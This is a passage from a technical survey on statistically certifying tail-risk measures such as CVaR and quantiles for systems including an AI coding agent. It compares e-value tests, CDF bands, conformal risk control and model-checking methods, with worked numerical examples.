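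Larsson and colleagues worked out all the possible bets, or e-variables, for a large family of hypotheses. The simplest hypothesis is that some function g of the loss has an average of at most zero. Every e-variable for a single run is then at most 1 + πg(x) for some stake π ≥ 0 that is small enough to keep 1 + πg(x) from ever being negative.

To certify that the 95th percentile is at most 12 hours, the tester must reject the hypothesis that fewer than 95% of runs lose 12 hours or less. The function g(x) is 1 − 0.95 for a loss of at most 12 hours and −0.95 for a larger one, so the largest stake is 1/0.95. At that stake, each run at or below 12 hours multiplies the tester's money by 1/0.95, about 1.053, and a run above 12 hours reduces it to zero. The tester has about $19.60 after 58 good runs and $20.60 after 59, which is the number of runs that Wilks's formula requires.

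No such bet exists for the mean. For the hypothesis that the mean is at most zero, with losses unlimited in both directions, g(x) is x. A sufficiently negative x makes the payout 1 + πx negative unless π is zero, so the tester can only keep the dollar. To certify that a nonnegative loss has a mean below c, the tester must reject the hypothesis that the mean is at least c. The payout is then 1 + π(c−x), which a sufficiently large x makes negative unless π is zero. If losses could not exceed B, the tester could stake up to 1/(B−c).

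### Refuting "CVaR is at most c"

Larsson and colleagues call it remarkable that CVaR, unlike the mean, allows a useful bet with no restriction on the losses at all. Their derivation uses the formula for CVaR as a minimum over t. If CVaR is at most c, then t + E[(X−t)+]/(1−β) is at most c for some t. The bettor doesn't know which t, so the bet must be fair for all of them, and its payout is the lowest that any t allows. For a given t below c, the largest stake gives a payout of

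(x−t)+ / ((1−β)(c−t)).

Let c be zero, so that t is negative:

- If the loss x is negative, any t between x and zero makes the numerator zero, so the payout is 0.
- If x is positive, the payout is 1/(1−β) times 1 + x/(−t). This falls towards 1/(1−β) as t goes to minus infinity, so the payout is 1/(1−β), or 20 at β = 0.95.
- If x is exactly zero, the payout is 1. A separate condition sets it, because CVaR can also be zero when t is zero.

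The bet is fair because its average payout is at most 1 whenever CVaR at level 0.95 is at most zero. If some losses are positive, the worst 5% of cases must include negative losses to offset them, so fewer than 5% of runs have a loss of zero or more. The average payout is then below 0.05 × 20 = 1. If no losses are positive, the payout is never more than 1.

A threshold of zero is natural when the loss is a difference, as when Karimi and colleagues compared the cost of a new admission rule with that of a baseline. A tester who stakes everything loses it all on the first stream of requests where the new rule does better. A tester who stakes 1/19 of the money each time doubles it whenever the new rule is worse and loses about 5% of it whenever the new rule is better. If the new rule is worse on 10% of streams, the money grows to 20 times its starting value in roughly 145 streams, which would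 refute the claim that the new rule does no worse than the baseline in the tail.

This bet uses only the sign of the loss, and apart from the payout at zero it is the same as the best bet against "the 95th percentile is at most zero". This makes the result less surprising. CVaR is never below the quantile, so evidence that the quantile exceeds c is also evidence that CVaR exceeds c. The same argument doesn't work for the mean, because if losses can be arbitrarily negative, a few of them can pull the mean below any given quantile.

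### Why no bet works against "CVaR is at least c"

To certify with 95% confidence that CVaR is below c, we must instead reject the hypothesis that CVaR is at least c.

Let h be an e-variable for that hypothesis, and pick any loss x. Consider a system that loses x with probability 1−p and M with probability p, where M is large enough to make CVaR at least c. The hypothesis is true of this system, so the average payout, (1−p)h(x) + p·h(M), is at most 1. Since h(M) is nonnegative, h(x) is at most 1/(1−p). Because p can be arbitrarily small, h(x) is at most 1, so the bettor cannot profit from any loss x.

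A bet on several runs can occasionally make a profit without giving any evidence of safety. Larsson and colleagues give the example of a bet that pays 2 if the second loss is larger than the first, 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. Its average payout is 1 under every distribution, safe or dangerous. More generally, by the mixing argument, if a bet on n runs is fair under every system with a CVaR of at least c, its average payout is at most 1 under every other system too, including a perfectly safe one.

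### Lower bounds without a ceiling

Bounds on CVaR have the same asymmetry. Thomas and Learned-Miller's upper bound requires knowing the largest possible loss, whereas their lower bound requires knowing only the smallest. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), a paper on planning under uncertainty, derives bounds with the same requirements and recovers Thomas and Learned-Miller's as a special case.

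The lower bound uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the sample's CDF can be from the true one. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the true CDF is at most 0.039 above the sample's at any point. The distribution with the smallest losses within that limit is the sample with its largest 3.9% of losses moved to the bottom of the range. Its CVaR at level 0.95 leaves out roughly the 39 largest observed losses and averages the next 50.

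For a typical sample from the coding agent, with 900 losses of zero, 90 of 1 hour and 10 of 10 hours, this gives a lower bound of 1 hour, while the true CVaR is 2.8 hours. The bound is valid, but it would still be 1 hour if the ten worst losses were 10,000 hours each, because it discards the losses that matter most.

Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, describes the general procedure, which is to draw a region around the sample's distribution that contains the true distribution with 95% confidence, and report the smallest value that the quantity of interest takes in that region. For example, data can show that a density has at least three peaks, but can never rule out further peaks too small to detect. The procedure works for quantities that an undetectable change in the distribution can raise a lot but lower only slightly. CVaR is one of these quantities,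 and its largest value over the same region is infinite.

Newer methods make better use of the sizes of the losses. To test whether a nonnegative loss has a mean of at most c, one multiplies the factors 1 − t + t·xᵢ/c over all runs, where t is a stake between 0 and 1. If t is chosen in advance, the product is an e-variable. Zhu and Duchi proved that the tester may instead choose the t that maximises the product after seeing the data, and still reject whenever the product reaches 1/δ. Choosing a parameter this way normally invalidates a test's guarantee. Wang and Zhao had conjectured in 2003 that the guarantee would hold here, and Ming, Shen and Wang proved it independently in 2026.

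For the same sample from the coding agent, the method gives a lower bound of about 0.13 hours on the mean, which is actually 0.19 hours. If one of the 10-hour losses had been a million hours, this bound would rise to about 19 hours. The new bound would also be a lower bound on CVaR, while the bound that ignores the 39 largest losses would stay at 1 hour.

Zhu and Duchi recommend their tests for data such as insurance losses, medical spending and computing costs, which may have no credible upper limit. One use they mention is certifying that average spending stays within a budget. No test can do this without an upper limit, though theirs can show that average spending exceeds the budget.

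### Checking forecasts of expected shortfall

One-sided evidence is useful to financial risk managers. A bank that forecasts its expected shortfall each day has an incentive to understate it, and a supervisor wants to notice quickly. *E-backtesting* treats each day's loss as a bet against the forecast. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) generalizes the method and credits Wang, Wang and Ziegel with the underlying results for VaR and expected shortfall. Some of the paper's own results assume that losses have a known lower limit.

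If the forecaster reports both a VaR of t and an expected shortfall of c, the natural bet pays (x−t)+/((1−β)(c−t)). This is the expression derived above, but t is now known. For the coding agent, t is 1 hour and c is 2.8, so a 10-hour loss pays 20 × 9/1.8 = 100 and losses of 1 hour or less pay nothing. Since 1% of runs lose 10 hours, the average payout is 1, as it should be for a correct forecast. If a run then loses 10,000 hours, the bet pays 111,100, and a tester who staked only 0.1% of their money ends up with about 112 times what they started with. One such loss would normally be enough to reject the forecast.

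*E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removes the need for the reported VaR. The evidence grows somewhat more slowly without that value, but the paper's methods control the rate of false alarms no matter when the supervisor stops. The paper applies them to daily forecasts for the NASDAQ stock index.

The same kind of monitor could track an AI agent in use and halt it once the evidence against its claimed CVaR reaches 20. But it could not justify approving the agent in the first place. Even after 1,000 runs without an alarm, the claimed CVaR may be far too low, because a rare ruinous loss may not have occurred yet.

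## How a known ceiling yields a CVaR bound, and what it costs

Suppose the tester knows before the test that no run of the coding agent can lose more than B hours. A rare loss that never appeared in the test can then raise CVaR only by a limited amount, so 1,000 runs are enough for a finite upper bound. The bound contains a term proportional to B that is often far larger than the contribution of the observed losses. Part of this term is unavoidable, and the rest depends on the method used to compute the bound.

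### From a CDF band to a bound

The tester starts with the sample's CDF, which gives the share of the n losses at or below each value, and lowers it everywhere by

ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1−δ, the lowered curve lies below the true CDF everywhere. Such a curve is called a CDF band. The guarantee follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which also gave the earlier lower bound. In the running example, ε is again 0.039.

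The sample's CDF reaches 1 at the largest observed loss, so the lowered curve reaches only 0.961 there. The data alone would allow the remaining 3.9% of the probability to lie anywhere above that loss, but the ceiling rules out losses beyond B. The tester assumes the worst case and puts all 3.9% at B, where the curve jumps to 1.

The completed curve is the CDF of an imaginary system. Whenever the band holds, this system's quantiles are at least as high as the real system's at every level. CVaR is an average of quantiles, so the imaginary system's CVaR is an upper bound on the real system's. Because the band covers all levels at once, the tester may choose β after seeing the losses, which a bound built for a single level doesn't allow.

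Snell and colleagues state the completion step in a form that also allows an infinite ceiling. With that ceiling, the bounds on quantiles up to level 0.961 stay the same, but the CVaR bound is infinite at every β.

Thomas and Learned-Miller's upper bound is this calculation in a single formula. With X_(n+1) set to B, it is

U = B − 1/(1−β) × Σ (X_(i+1) − X_(i)) × (i/n − ε − β)+, with i running from 1 to n.

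The formula starts at B and subtracts an amount for each gap between neighbouring losses where the lowered curve is above β. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, derive a version that is easier to read:

U = w × B + (1 − w) × (the sample's CVaR at level β + ε), where w = ε/(1−β).

Here w is the share of the worst 1−β of cases for which the tester must assume the loss equals the ceiling B. If ε is 1−β or more, the tester must assume this for the whole tail, so the bound is B.

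For the coding agent, let B be 1,000 hours, and use the same typical sample as before, with ten losses of 10 hours. The share w of the tail assigned the loss B is 0.039/0.05, or about 77%. The other 23% is assigned the average of the largest 1.1% of observed losses, which is about 9 hours. The bound is therefore 774 + 2 = 776 hours, while the true CVaR is 2.8 hours. Almost all of the bound comes from the ceiling, so a ceiling of 2,000 hours would give a bound of 1,550 hours.

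The upper bound depends on the largest possible loss but not on the smallest. Thomas and Learned-Miller wrote in one passage of their paper that it did not depend on the largest, and Thomas later corrected this in the errata.

### Brown's bound

Brown published an earlier bound in 2007. As Pariente and Indelman restate it, the tester takes the sample's CVaR at level β and adds

(B − A) × √(5 ln(3/δ) / ((1−β)n)),

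where A is the smallest possible loss. With A = 0, the running example gives an addition of 0.64B, so the coding agent's bound would be about 643 hours. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because Brown's proof requires a continuous loss and repair hours with only three possible values are not continuous. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound has no such requirement.

As the tail shrinks, Thomas and Learned-Miller's ceiling term grows like 1/(1−β), while Brown's grows like the square root of 1/(1−β) but has larger constants. If all observed losses are close to zero and δ is 0.05, Brown's bound is smaller when the tail makes up less than about 7% of cases.

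Neither bound is close to the best possible. For losses between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves an inequality in which CVaR essentially replaces the range of the loss under the square root. When the tail is mild, CVaR is much smaller than the range, which makes the error term smaller too. The true CVaR is unknown, but rearranging the inequality gives a bound that uses the sample's CVaR instead.

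### The lowest possible price

To find out how much of the ceiling term is unavoidable, we can return to the system that loses M hours with probability p and nothing otherwise, and set M equal to B. After n zeros, a valid bound must be at least pB/(1−β) for every p at which a clean record has a probability above δ. These values of p go up to 1 − δ^(1/n), so after n zero losses every valid upper bound on CVaR is at least

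B × (1 − δ^(1/n)) / (1−β).

With 1,000 runs, this floor is 0.06B. The formula holds as long as 1 − δ^(1/n) is at most 1−β, which takes at least 59 runs in the running example. With fewer runs, the M-hour losses could fill the entire worst 5% of cases, so the bound has to be B. Wilks's formula gives the same minimum of 59, so a clean test that is too short to bound the 95th percentile can't bound the tail average below B either.

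A very simple certificate reaches the floor. It uses the earlier result that the largest of 1,000 losses bounds the 99.7th percentile. The tester puts the remaining 0.3% of the probability at B and treats all other runs as if they had the largest observed loss. This gives

U = X_(n) + (B − X_(n)) × (1 − δ^(1/n)) / (1−β).

If every loss is zero, U is exactly 0.06B, so no general argument can prove a floor above that. For the coding agent, whose largest observed loss is 10 hours, U is 69 hours, about a tenth of either published bound. The certificate uses only the largest observed loss, so it gives a poor bound when even one loss is close to B. Still, it shows that most of the 776 hours came from a loose method.

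The bound can also be unavoidably loose when the record contains some losses. Suppose we add a 0.1% chance of losing B hours to any system with nonnegative losses. Its CVaR at level 0.95 is then at least 0.02B, but there is a 37% chance that the added loss never occurs in 1,000 runs. By the argument of the previous section, a valid rule can give the original system a bound below 0.02B in at most 0.05/0.37, or 14%, of tests. If B is 1,000 hours, the bound is therefore at least 20 hours in at least 86% of tests, even for an agent whose true CVaR is 2.8 hours.

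### How many runs a ceiling demands

Suppose the tester wants to certify that CVaR is at most τ hours. The floor has to be at or below τ, which requires roughly

n = B × ln(1/δ) / ((1−β)τ)

runs. For B = 1,000 and τ = 1, this is about 60,000 runs, all of them without any loss. The number grows in proportion to B, so a ceiling ten times as high requires ten times as many runs. It also grows in proportion to 1/(1−β), and moving from the worst 5% of cases to the worst 1% multiplies it by five. Confidence is cheaper, since going from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number by only 2.3.

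With a loose method, the number of runs required grows with the square of B/τ. The table compares the floor with the two published bounds for a clean record at β = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. For Brown's bound, a clean record means losses just above zero, because the theorem assumes a continuous loss.

| | Bound after 1,000 runs | Fewest runs for a bound below B | Runs for a bound of 1 hour if B = 1,000 |
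|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for any valid method | 0.06B | 59 | 60,000 |
| Brown | 0.64B | 410 | 410 million |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 0.77B | 600 | 600 million |

A better method can therefore cut the number of runs by a factor of several thousand here, but no method can get below 60,000. Planning for only 60,000 is optimistic, because a real agent will have some losses, and a tester who sees them needs more runs to reach the same bound.

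### Bands that fit the tail more closely

The DKW band is loose in the tail because it lowers the sample's CDF by the same amount everywhere, even though the sampling error is smaller in the tail. With 1,000 runs, the share of the population below the sample's median loss typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points from test to test, while the share above the largest loss is usually a fraction of a percentage point.

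Snell and colleagues' method, Quantile Risk Control, can use a band that takes this into account, built from a statistic that Berk and Jones proposed in 1979. The share of the population at or below X_(k) has the beta distribution used earlier. For each rank k, the tester sets a lower limit that this share falls below with the same small probability s, choosing s so that all n limits hold together with probability 1−δ. The limits remain valid if losses tie.

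At the highest rank the limit is s^(1/n). The value of s must be at most δ but never has to be below δ/n, because if each of n limits fails with probability δ/n, the probability that at least one of them fails is at most δ. With 1,000 runs, the band therefore places between 0.3% and 1% of the probability at the ceiling, compared with 3.9% for the DKW band. If every run had zero loss, the bound on CVaR is between 0.06B and 0.20B.

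Snell and colleagues improve this further by dropping the ranks that have no effect on the quantiles from β upward. In the running example, at most 39 ranks remain (962 to 1,000). Fewer limits must hold simultaneously, so s can be larger, and the bound after a clean record is at most 0.13B.

Snell and colleagues tested the methods on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of objects from 80 categories. A neural network gives each category a score, and the system reports every category whose score passes a threshold. The loss combines missed objects with false reports and lies between 0 and 1, so B = 1 follows from its definition. In each of 1,000 trials, they used 500 images to choose among 500 thresholds and compute a guarantee for the CVaR at level 0.9. They then measured the actual CVaR on 1,500 other images.

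| Method | Guaranteed CVaR | Actual CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Berk–Jones, upper ranks only | 0.419 | 0.207 |
| Berk–Jones, all ranks | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Order statistics at 50 levels | 0.454 | 0.208 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (equal width everywhere) | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| DKW at 50 levels | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The best guarantee was about twice the actual value, and the worst was the ceiling itself. Much of this looseness comes from choosing among 500 thresholds, because each threshold's band may fail with probability at most 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. At that confidence, a constant-width band lowers the CDF by about 0.096, so the bound treats 96% of the worst tenth of cases as if their losses were at the ceiling.

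Even the tightest possible band must assign the ceiling loss to 18% of that tenth, which accounts for 0.18 of the 0.419 guarantee. If the team had fixed one threshold before looking at the data, this unavoidable share would have been only 6%. The bottom row has another problem because using DKW at 50 separate levels divides the allowed failure probability 50 more ways, so every threshold gets a guarantee of 1 and there is no basis for choosing between them. A system that reports every category or none has an actual loss of 0.5.

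The CVaR guarantees were also conservative. None failed in 1,000 trials, even though up to 5% could have. For the mean, which gives the top of the distribution a tenth of the weight that this CVaR does, the best method guaranteed a loss of at most 0.055, and the actual loss was 0.048.

### The unseen loss in conformal risk control

Conformal risk control offers a weaker promise about the mean, and the ceiling enters it in an especially simple way. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a system with an adjustable setting, where a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any case. The tester chooses the least cautious setting for which

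(the sum of the n losses + B) / (n+1) ≤ the target.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most the target. Because that case's loss is at most B, adding it to the test set keeps the average of all n+1 losses at the chosen setting within the target. The least cautious setting that keeps this average within the target doesn't depend on which of the n+1 cases came last. At that setting, the next case therefore has the same expected loss as any other, and that expected loss is at most the target. The chosen setting is at least as cautious, so its loss on the next case is no larger.

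The rule thus counts the unseen loss as B, which adds B/(n+1) to the average. If losses can't be negative, the rule can't meet a target below B/(n+1), and for such a target it uses the most cautious setting available. The added term hardly matters when the loss is a proportion. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target of 10% for the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses. With 1,000 images, the added term was 0.1 percentage points, and the average share missed was 9.87%.

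For the coding agent, with a ceiling of B = 1,000 hours, the ceiling adds almost exactly 1 hour to the bound after 1,000 runs. Meeting a target of half an hour would take at least 1,999 runs, even if every loss were zero. The rule also applies to CVaR through Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, if we treat t + (X−t)₊/(1−β) as the loss for a fixed t. At β = 0.95 and t = 0, this multiplies the loss and its ceiling by 20, so the same 1,000 runs add about 20 hours to the bound.

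The guarantee is weaker than a certificate because it holds only on average over all the tests the team might have run. The setting chosen from a particular test may well have an expected loss above the target.

### From an average to a stated confidence

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, show how the bound changes when the tester asks for 95% confidence instead. Bayesian quadrature estimates the area under a curve from only a few known points. The mean loss is the area under the quantile curve Q(p). The n sorted losses are points on this curve, but the tester doesn't know the level p of each.

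These levels divide the range from 0 to 1 into n+1 gaps. For a continuous loss, the widths of the gaps follow the same distribution whatever the system, a Dirichlet distribution in which every way of dividing the range is equally likely. Snell and Griffiths assume that the curve is as high as it can be within each gap, so each gap gets the loss at its upper end and the last gap gets B. If U₁ to U_(n+1) are the random widths, the mean loss is at most

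L⁺ = U₁X_(1) + … + UₙX_(n) + U_(n+1)B.

Each width averages 1/(n+1), so the average of L⁺ is the quantity that conformal risk control compares with the target. Snell and Griffiths instead require L⁺ to be below the target with 95% probability. After 1,000 losses of zero, L⁺ is the last width times B. Its average is 0.001B and its 95th percentile is 0.003B, so requiring 95% confidence triples the amount the ceiling adds. The 95th percentile is also the lowest valid 95% bound on the mean when all 1,000 observed losses are zero.

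In their test on MS-COCO, Snell and Griffiths drew 10,000 random splits, each with 1,000 images for choosing the setting. Conformal risk control exceeded the target risk in 44% of the splits, which is consistent with its guarantee about average risk. A rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded losses, never exceeded the target but reported an average of 3.57 categories per image. The new rule exceeded the target in 5.1% of splits and reported an average of 3.04. Its 95% is a Bayesian probability about the system given the observed losses, valid for any prior consistent with them. It therefore isn't a certificate in the sense defined at the start, though the test suggests that the two kinds of guarantee were close in this case. The guarantee also depends on B being a true ceiling on the loss.

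*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for CVaR. The method considers a future batch of m cases and all the ways its cases could fall into the n+1 intervals between the sorted test losses, with the last interval ending at the ceiling. All these ways are equally likely before either sample is drawn. The method assigns each case the loss at the upper end of its interval, computes the CVaR for each way and reports a value at least as high as the CVaR in a share 1−δ of them. For a large batch and a clean record of 1,000 runs, this again gives the floor of 0.06B.

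When 200 MS-COCO images were used to choose the setting, the measured CVaR differed from the target by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.325 for the truncated Berk–Jones method. The system could therefore report 3.3 categories per image instead of 6.8. The measured CVaR stayed within the target in 96% of repetitions, compared with 100% for the older method. The guarantee is also narrower, because it covers the CVaR of a batch of 500 cases and not the CVaR of the system itself. Shi and colleagues also tested a method that relies on a large-sample approximation, but it stayed within the target in only 84% of repetitions, too few to count as valid.

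Two other papers from 2026 refine conformal risk control without removing the ceiling. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) note that the original rule usually leaves part of its risk allowance unused. Their method still starts from a bound on the unseen loss, but it redistributes the unused part and is never more cautious than the original. On an image-classification task with 50 test cases and a target of 15%, it raised the average risk from 14.21% to 14.95% and cut the number of reported labels from 10.77 to 8.92.

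*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) drops the requirement that more caution never increases the loss. Its main theorem instead requires stability, which means that adding or removing one case changes the risk of the chosen setting only slightly. The proof doesn't use a ceiling, but applying the theorem requires showing that a given rule is stable, and Angelopoulos does this for losses between 0 and 1. With such a loss, one case can change the average by at most 1/(n+1). This limit would not hold if a single loss could be arbitrarily large.

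### Deriving a ceiling from the system's design

All these methods assume B is known. Researchers in statistical model checking, a branch of software verification, have studied how to derive it. Their tools simulate a formal model of a system many times and estimate the average "reward" of a run, which can be any nonnegative quantity that accumulates, such as a cost or a delay.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues surveyed statistical model checking tools in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) and found that many computed intervals from the central limit theorem. In one of their examples, a very large reward occurs about once in 1,000 runs. After 500 simulations, a nominal 95% interval contained the true mean only 39% of the time, which is roughly the chance that 500 runs include the large reward. Two tools, COSMOS and Plasma Lab, used Hoeffding's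 inequality when the reward had an obvious ceiling. Without one, COSMOS used the central limit theorem, and Plasma Lab gave an estimate with no error bounds.

Budde and colleagues derive the ceiling from the model's description. If a run stops after c steps and no state earns more than r, the run visits at most c+1 states, so its total reward is at most

B = (c+1) × r.

The tool can read c and r from the description without exploring the model's states, which may number in the billions. It then completes a DKW band at B and computes the mean of the resulting curve.

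An AI developer can do something similar by limiting what an agent can do. If the developer stops the coding agent after 200 actions, and access controls ensure that undoing any one action takes at most 50 hours, then B is 10,000 hours. This ceiling is justified but probably far too high, because it assumes every action does the greatest possible damage. With it, certifying a CVaR of 1 hour would take at least 600,000 clean runs. If the developer could show that total damage never exceeds 1,000 hours, 60,000 might be enough. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) warned of the same problem in model checking, where limits derived from the largest reward per step may be too conservative to be useful.

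Many models have no step limit. A process that earns 1 at each step and stops with probability one half after each has a mean total reward of 2, but the total has no ceiling. Budde and colleagues prove that a finite upper bound is still possible for a Markov chain, a model that moves at random between a finite number of states. The tester has to know limits on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward in any state. These limits bound how often very long runs can occur, and therefore how much they can add to the mean. The tester can then ignore runs beyond some length and introduce only a small, known error.

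The length is far too great to be practical. For a chain with five states, a smallest transition probability of 0.05, a largest reward of 1 and an allowed error of 1, it is more than 100 million blocks of five steps. An AI agent working with real software also doesn't come with a list of states and transition probabilities. For rewards without a step limit, Budde and colleagues' own tool, MODES, reports only a lower bound on the mean by default.

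A later version of MODES can give a finite interval for CVaR without a known ceiling, because it averages the *lowest* outcomes and so leaves out the top of the distribution. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) ran it 1,000 times on a model with 17 billion states and no known limit on the reward. The interval for the mean was 11.82 to infinity, while the interval for CVaR at level 0.3, the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes, was 7.28 to 9.21. For the highest 30%, the same band would give an interval that extends to infinity.

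## Capping the loss, or averaging only up to a chosen quantile

A tester who doesn't know an upper bound on the loss can still certify a finite bound on the tail by measuring something other than CVaR. One option is to cap the loss at a chosen value c, so that any larger loss counts as c. The other is to average the quantiles from β up to a chosen level below 1. Both leave out part of CVaR, and the test data can't bound the size of that part.

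### What a cap leaves out

Capping the loss at c leaves every quantile below c unchanged and lowers the others to c. At level p, the quantile therefore falls by (Q(p)−c)+. CVaR falls by the integral of this amount from β to 1, divided by 1−β. If c is at or above the β-quantile, the amount is zero at every level below β, so we can start the integral at 0 instead, which makes it the mean of (X−c)+. This gives

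CVaR of X = CVaR of the capped loss + E[(X−c)+] / (1−β).

If c is below the β-quantile, the right-hand side is Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression at t = c, which is still an upper bound on CVaR.

The capped loss can't exceed c, so every method that needs a ceiling works for the first term. Suppose the tester caps the coding agent's loss at 100 hours, and the largest of 1,000 test losses is 10 hours. The simple certificate based on the largest loss then bounds the capped CVaR by 10 + 0.06 × 90, or about 15.4 hours. The tester doesn't have to show that the agent's actual losses never exceed 100 hours, because the cap only defines what the tester is measuring.

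The mean in the second term is the probability that a loss exceeds c, multiplied by the average excess among the runs that exceed it. The probability is easy to bound because the number of exceedances is binomial, as in the proof for quantiles. After n runs without an exceedance, the exceedance rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/n) with confidence 1 − δ, which is about 3/n at δ = 0.05. With 1,000 runs, the bound is 0.3% after no exceedance, 0.47% after one and 1.7% after ten. The tester has to choose c before the test, unless c is at or above the largest observed loss. The bound on the 99.7th percentile covers all values of c in that range at once.

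The average excess is the mean of a loss without a ceiling, so the data can't bound it from above. After a test with no exceedance, there isn't even one observation of it. The most the tester can offer is a conditional statement. If m is the average excess over c, and no test loss exceeds c, then with 95% confidence

CVaR ≤ X_(n) + 0.06 × (c + m − X_(n)).

This is the earlier certificate with the ceiling B replaced by c + m, the average loss among runs above c. For the coding agent, assuming that m is at most 500 hours gives a bound of about 45 hours. The test provides everything in this calculation except m.

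### How much can be missing

The Pareto distribution is a standard model of a heavy tail. Here the loss is at least 1 hour and exceeds x hours with probability x^(−a), where a is the tail index. For a above 1, the 95th percentile is 20^(1/a) hours, CVaR is a/(a−1) times that percentile, and capping losses at c hours lowers CVaR by 20 × c^(1−a)/(a−1) hours. The table uses a cap of 100 hours.

| Tail index | Chance of exceeding 100 hours | CVaR of the capped loss | Removed by the cap | Full CVaR |
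|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 8.7 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 18.1 | 4.0 | 22.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.63% | 41.4 | 126.2 | 167.6 |
| 1 | 1% | 52.2 | infinite | infinite |

The capped CVaR is a good summary at a tail index of 1.5, but it leaves out three quarters of the total at 1.1 and an infinite amount at 1 or below. The number of exceedances is a poor way to tell which case applies. A test of 1,000 runs has on average about six losses above 100 hours if the index is 1.1 and ten if it is 1, so a tester could easily see eight in either case.

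A higher cap leaves out less, and in the limit nothing. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) includes an axiom that the risk of the capped loss approaches the risk of the original as the cap rises. But convergence can be extremely slow, and at an index of 1.1 the cap would have to be about 10^17 hours to leave out only 4 hours. A higher cap also weakens the certificate, since after 1,000 runs with zero loss the bound on the capped CVaR is 0.06 times the cap. Some estimators raise the cap as the sample grows, but they require an assumption about the tail to control what remains above it.

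### Insurance with a limit

Insurance contracts often have this form. A policy with a limit of 100 hours covers the loss up to that point, and a second insurer may cover the layer from 100 to 1,000 hours. If no test loss exceeded 100 hours, the second insurer covers part of the loss in at most 0.3% of cases and never more than 900 hours. It therefore covers at most 2.7 hours on average, and its layer adds at most 54 hours to the CVaR of the full loss. More layers can extend this to larger losses, but any loss above the last limit is still unbounded.

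For an insurer whose liability ends at 100 hours, the capped CVaR takes in everything it can lose, and whoever suffered the harm bears any loss beyond that. Limited liability has a similar effect. Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013), in *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords*, give the example of Barings Bank, which failed in 1995. They argue that the bank would have survived if its Singapore unit had been a separate institution, because the unit could have gone bankrupt alone. That would have capped the parent's loss, but not the losses of the unit's creditors. A regulator concerned with total harm therefore needs to count losses above the cap as well. An AI severity scale with a top grade can impose the same kind of cap, even if it isn't described as one.

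### Stopping the average at a quantile

The other approach averages the quantiles from β up to a level γ below 1:

1/(γ−β) × ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from β to γ.

Snell and colleagues call this a VaR-interval, and the finance literature calls it range value-at-risk. Setting the upper level to 1 gives the full tail average (*Range Value-at-Risk*, 2020). Shrinking the interval to its lower end gives VaR at that level (*Dynamic portfolio selection under range value-at-risk with logarithmic returns*, 2026).

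For the coding agent, the average from 0.95 to 0.99 is 1 hour, because every quantile in that range is 1 hour. Extending the range to 0.995 includes half of the 10-hour runs and raises the average to 2 hours. If the loss in each of those runs were 10,000 hours instead, the average up to 0.995 would be about 1,112 hours, but the average up to 0.99 would still be 1 hour. The measure therefore reflects the size of a loss only if the loss is common enough to affect quantiles below γ.

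No quantile in the interval exceeds Q(γ), so any upper bound on Q(γ) also bounds their average. By Wilks's formula, the largest of 299 test losses is such a bound for γ = 0.99. A CDF band usually gives a tighter bound on the average because it bounds each quantile in the interval separately. This bound is finite without a ceiling on the loss if the band reaches γ at the largest observed loss. With 1,000 runs, the constant-width DKW band reaches only 0.961 there, while the Berk–Jones band reaches at least 0.990.

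Snell and colleagues included this measure in the MS-COCO experiment described earlier, using the interval from 0.85 to 0.95.

| Method | Guaranteed average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Berk–Jones, only the ranks relevant to the interval | 0.182 | 0.137 |
| Berk–Jones, all ranks | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| Order statistics at 10 levels | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (equal width everywhere) | 0.581 | 0.144 |
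| DKW at 10 levels | 0.744 | 0.146 |

The best guarantee was a third above the actual value, whereas the best guarantee for CVaR at level 0.9 was twice the actual value. At the confidence needed for 500 thresholds, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band reaches only about 0.904, short of the upper level of 0.95, so the method has to assign the maximum loss of 1 to the levels in between. Those levels account for about 0.46 of the band's guarantee of 0.581. If the loss had no ceiling, that guarantee would be infinite. The Berk–Jones band reaches about 0.97 or higher, so its guarantee doesn't use the ceiling.

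The newer method of Shi and colleagues controls the same interval more tightly for a batch of 500 future cases. With 200 test images and a required confidence of 90%, the measured average differed from the target by 0.066, compared with 0.309 for the best Berk–Jones method. The average under the newer method stayed within the target in 90.4% of repetitions. The method needs a ceiling on the loss, but the ceiling can affect the average only if more than 25 of the 500 future cases exceed the largest test loss, which has a probability below one in 5,000.

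### Robustness against subadditivity

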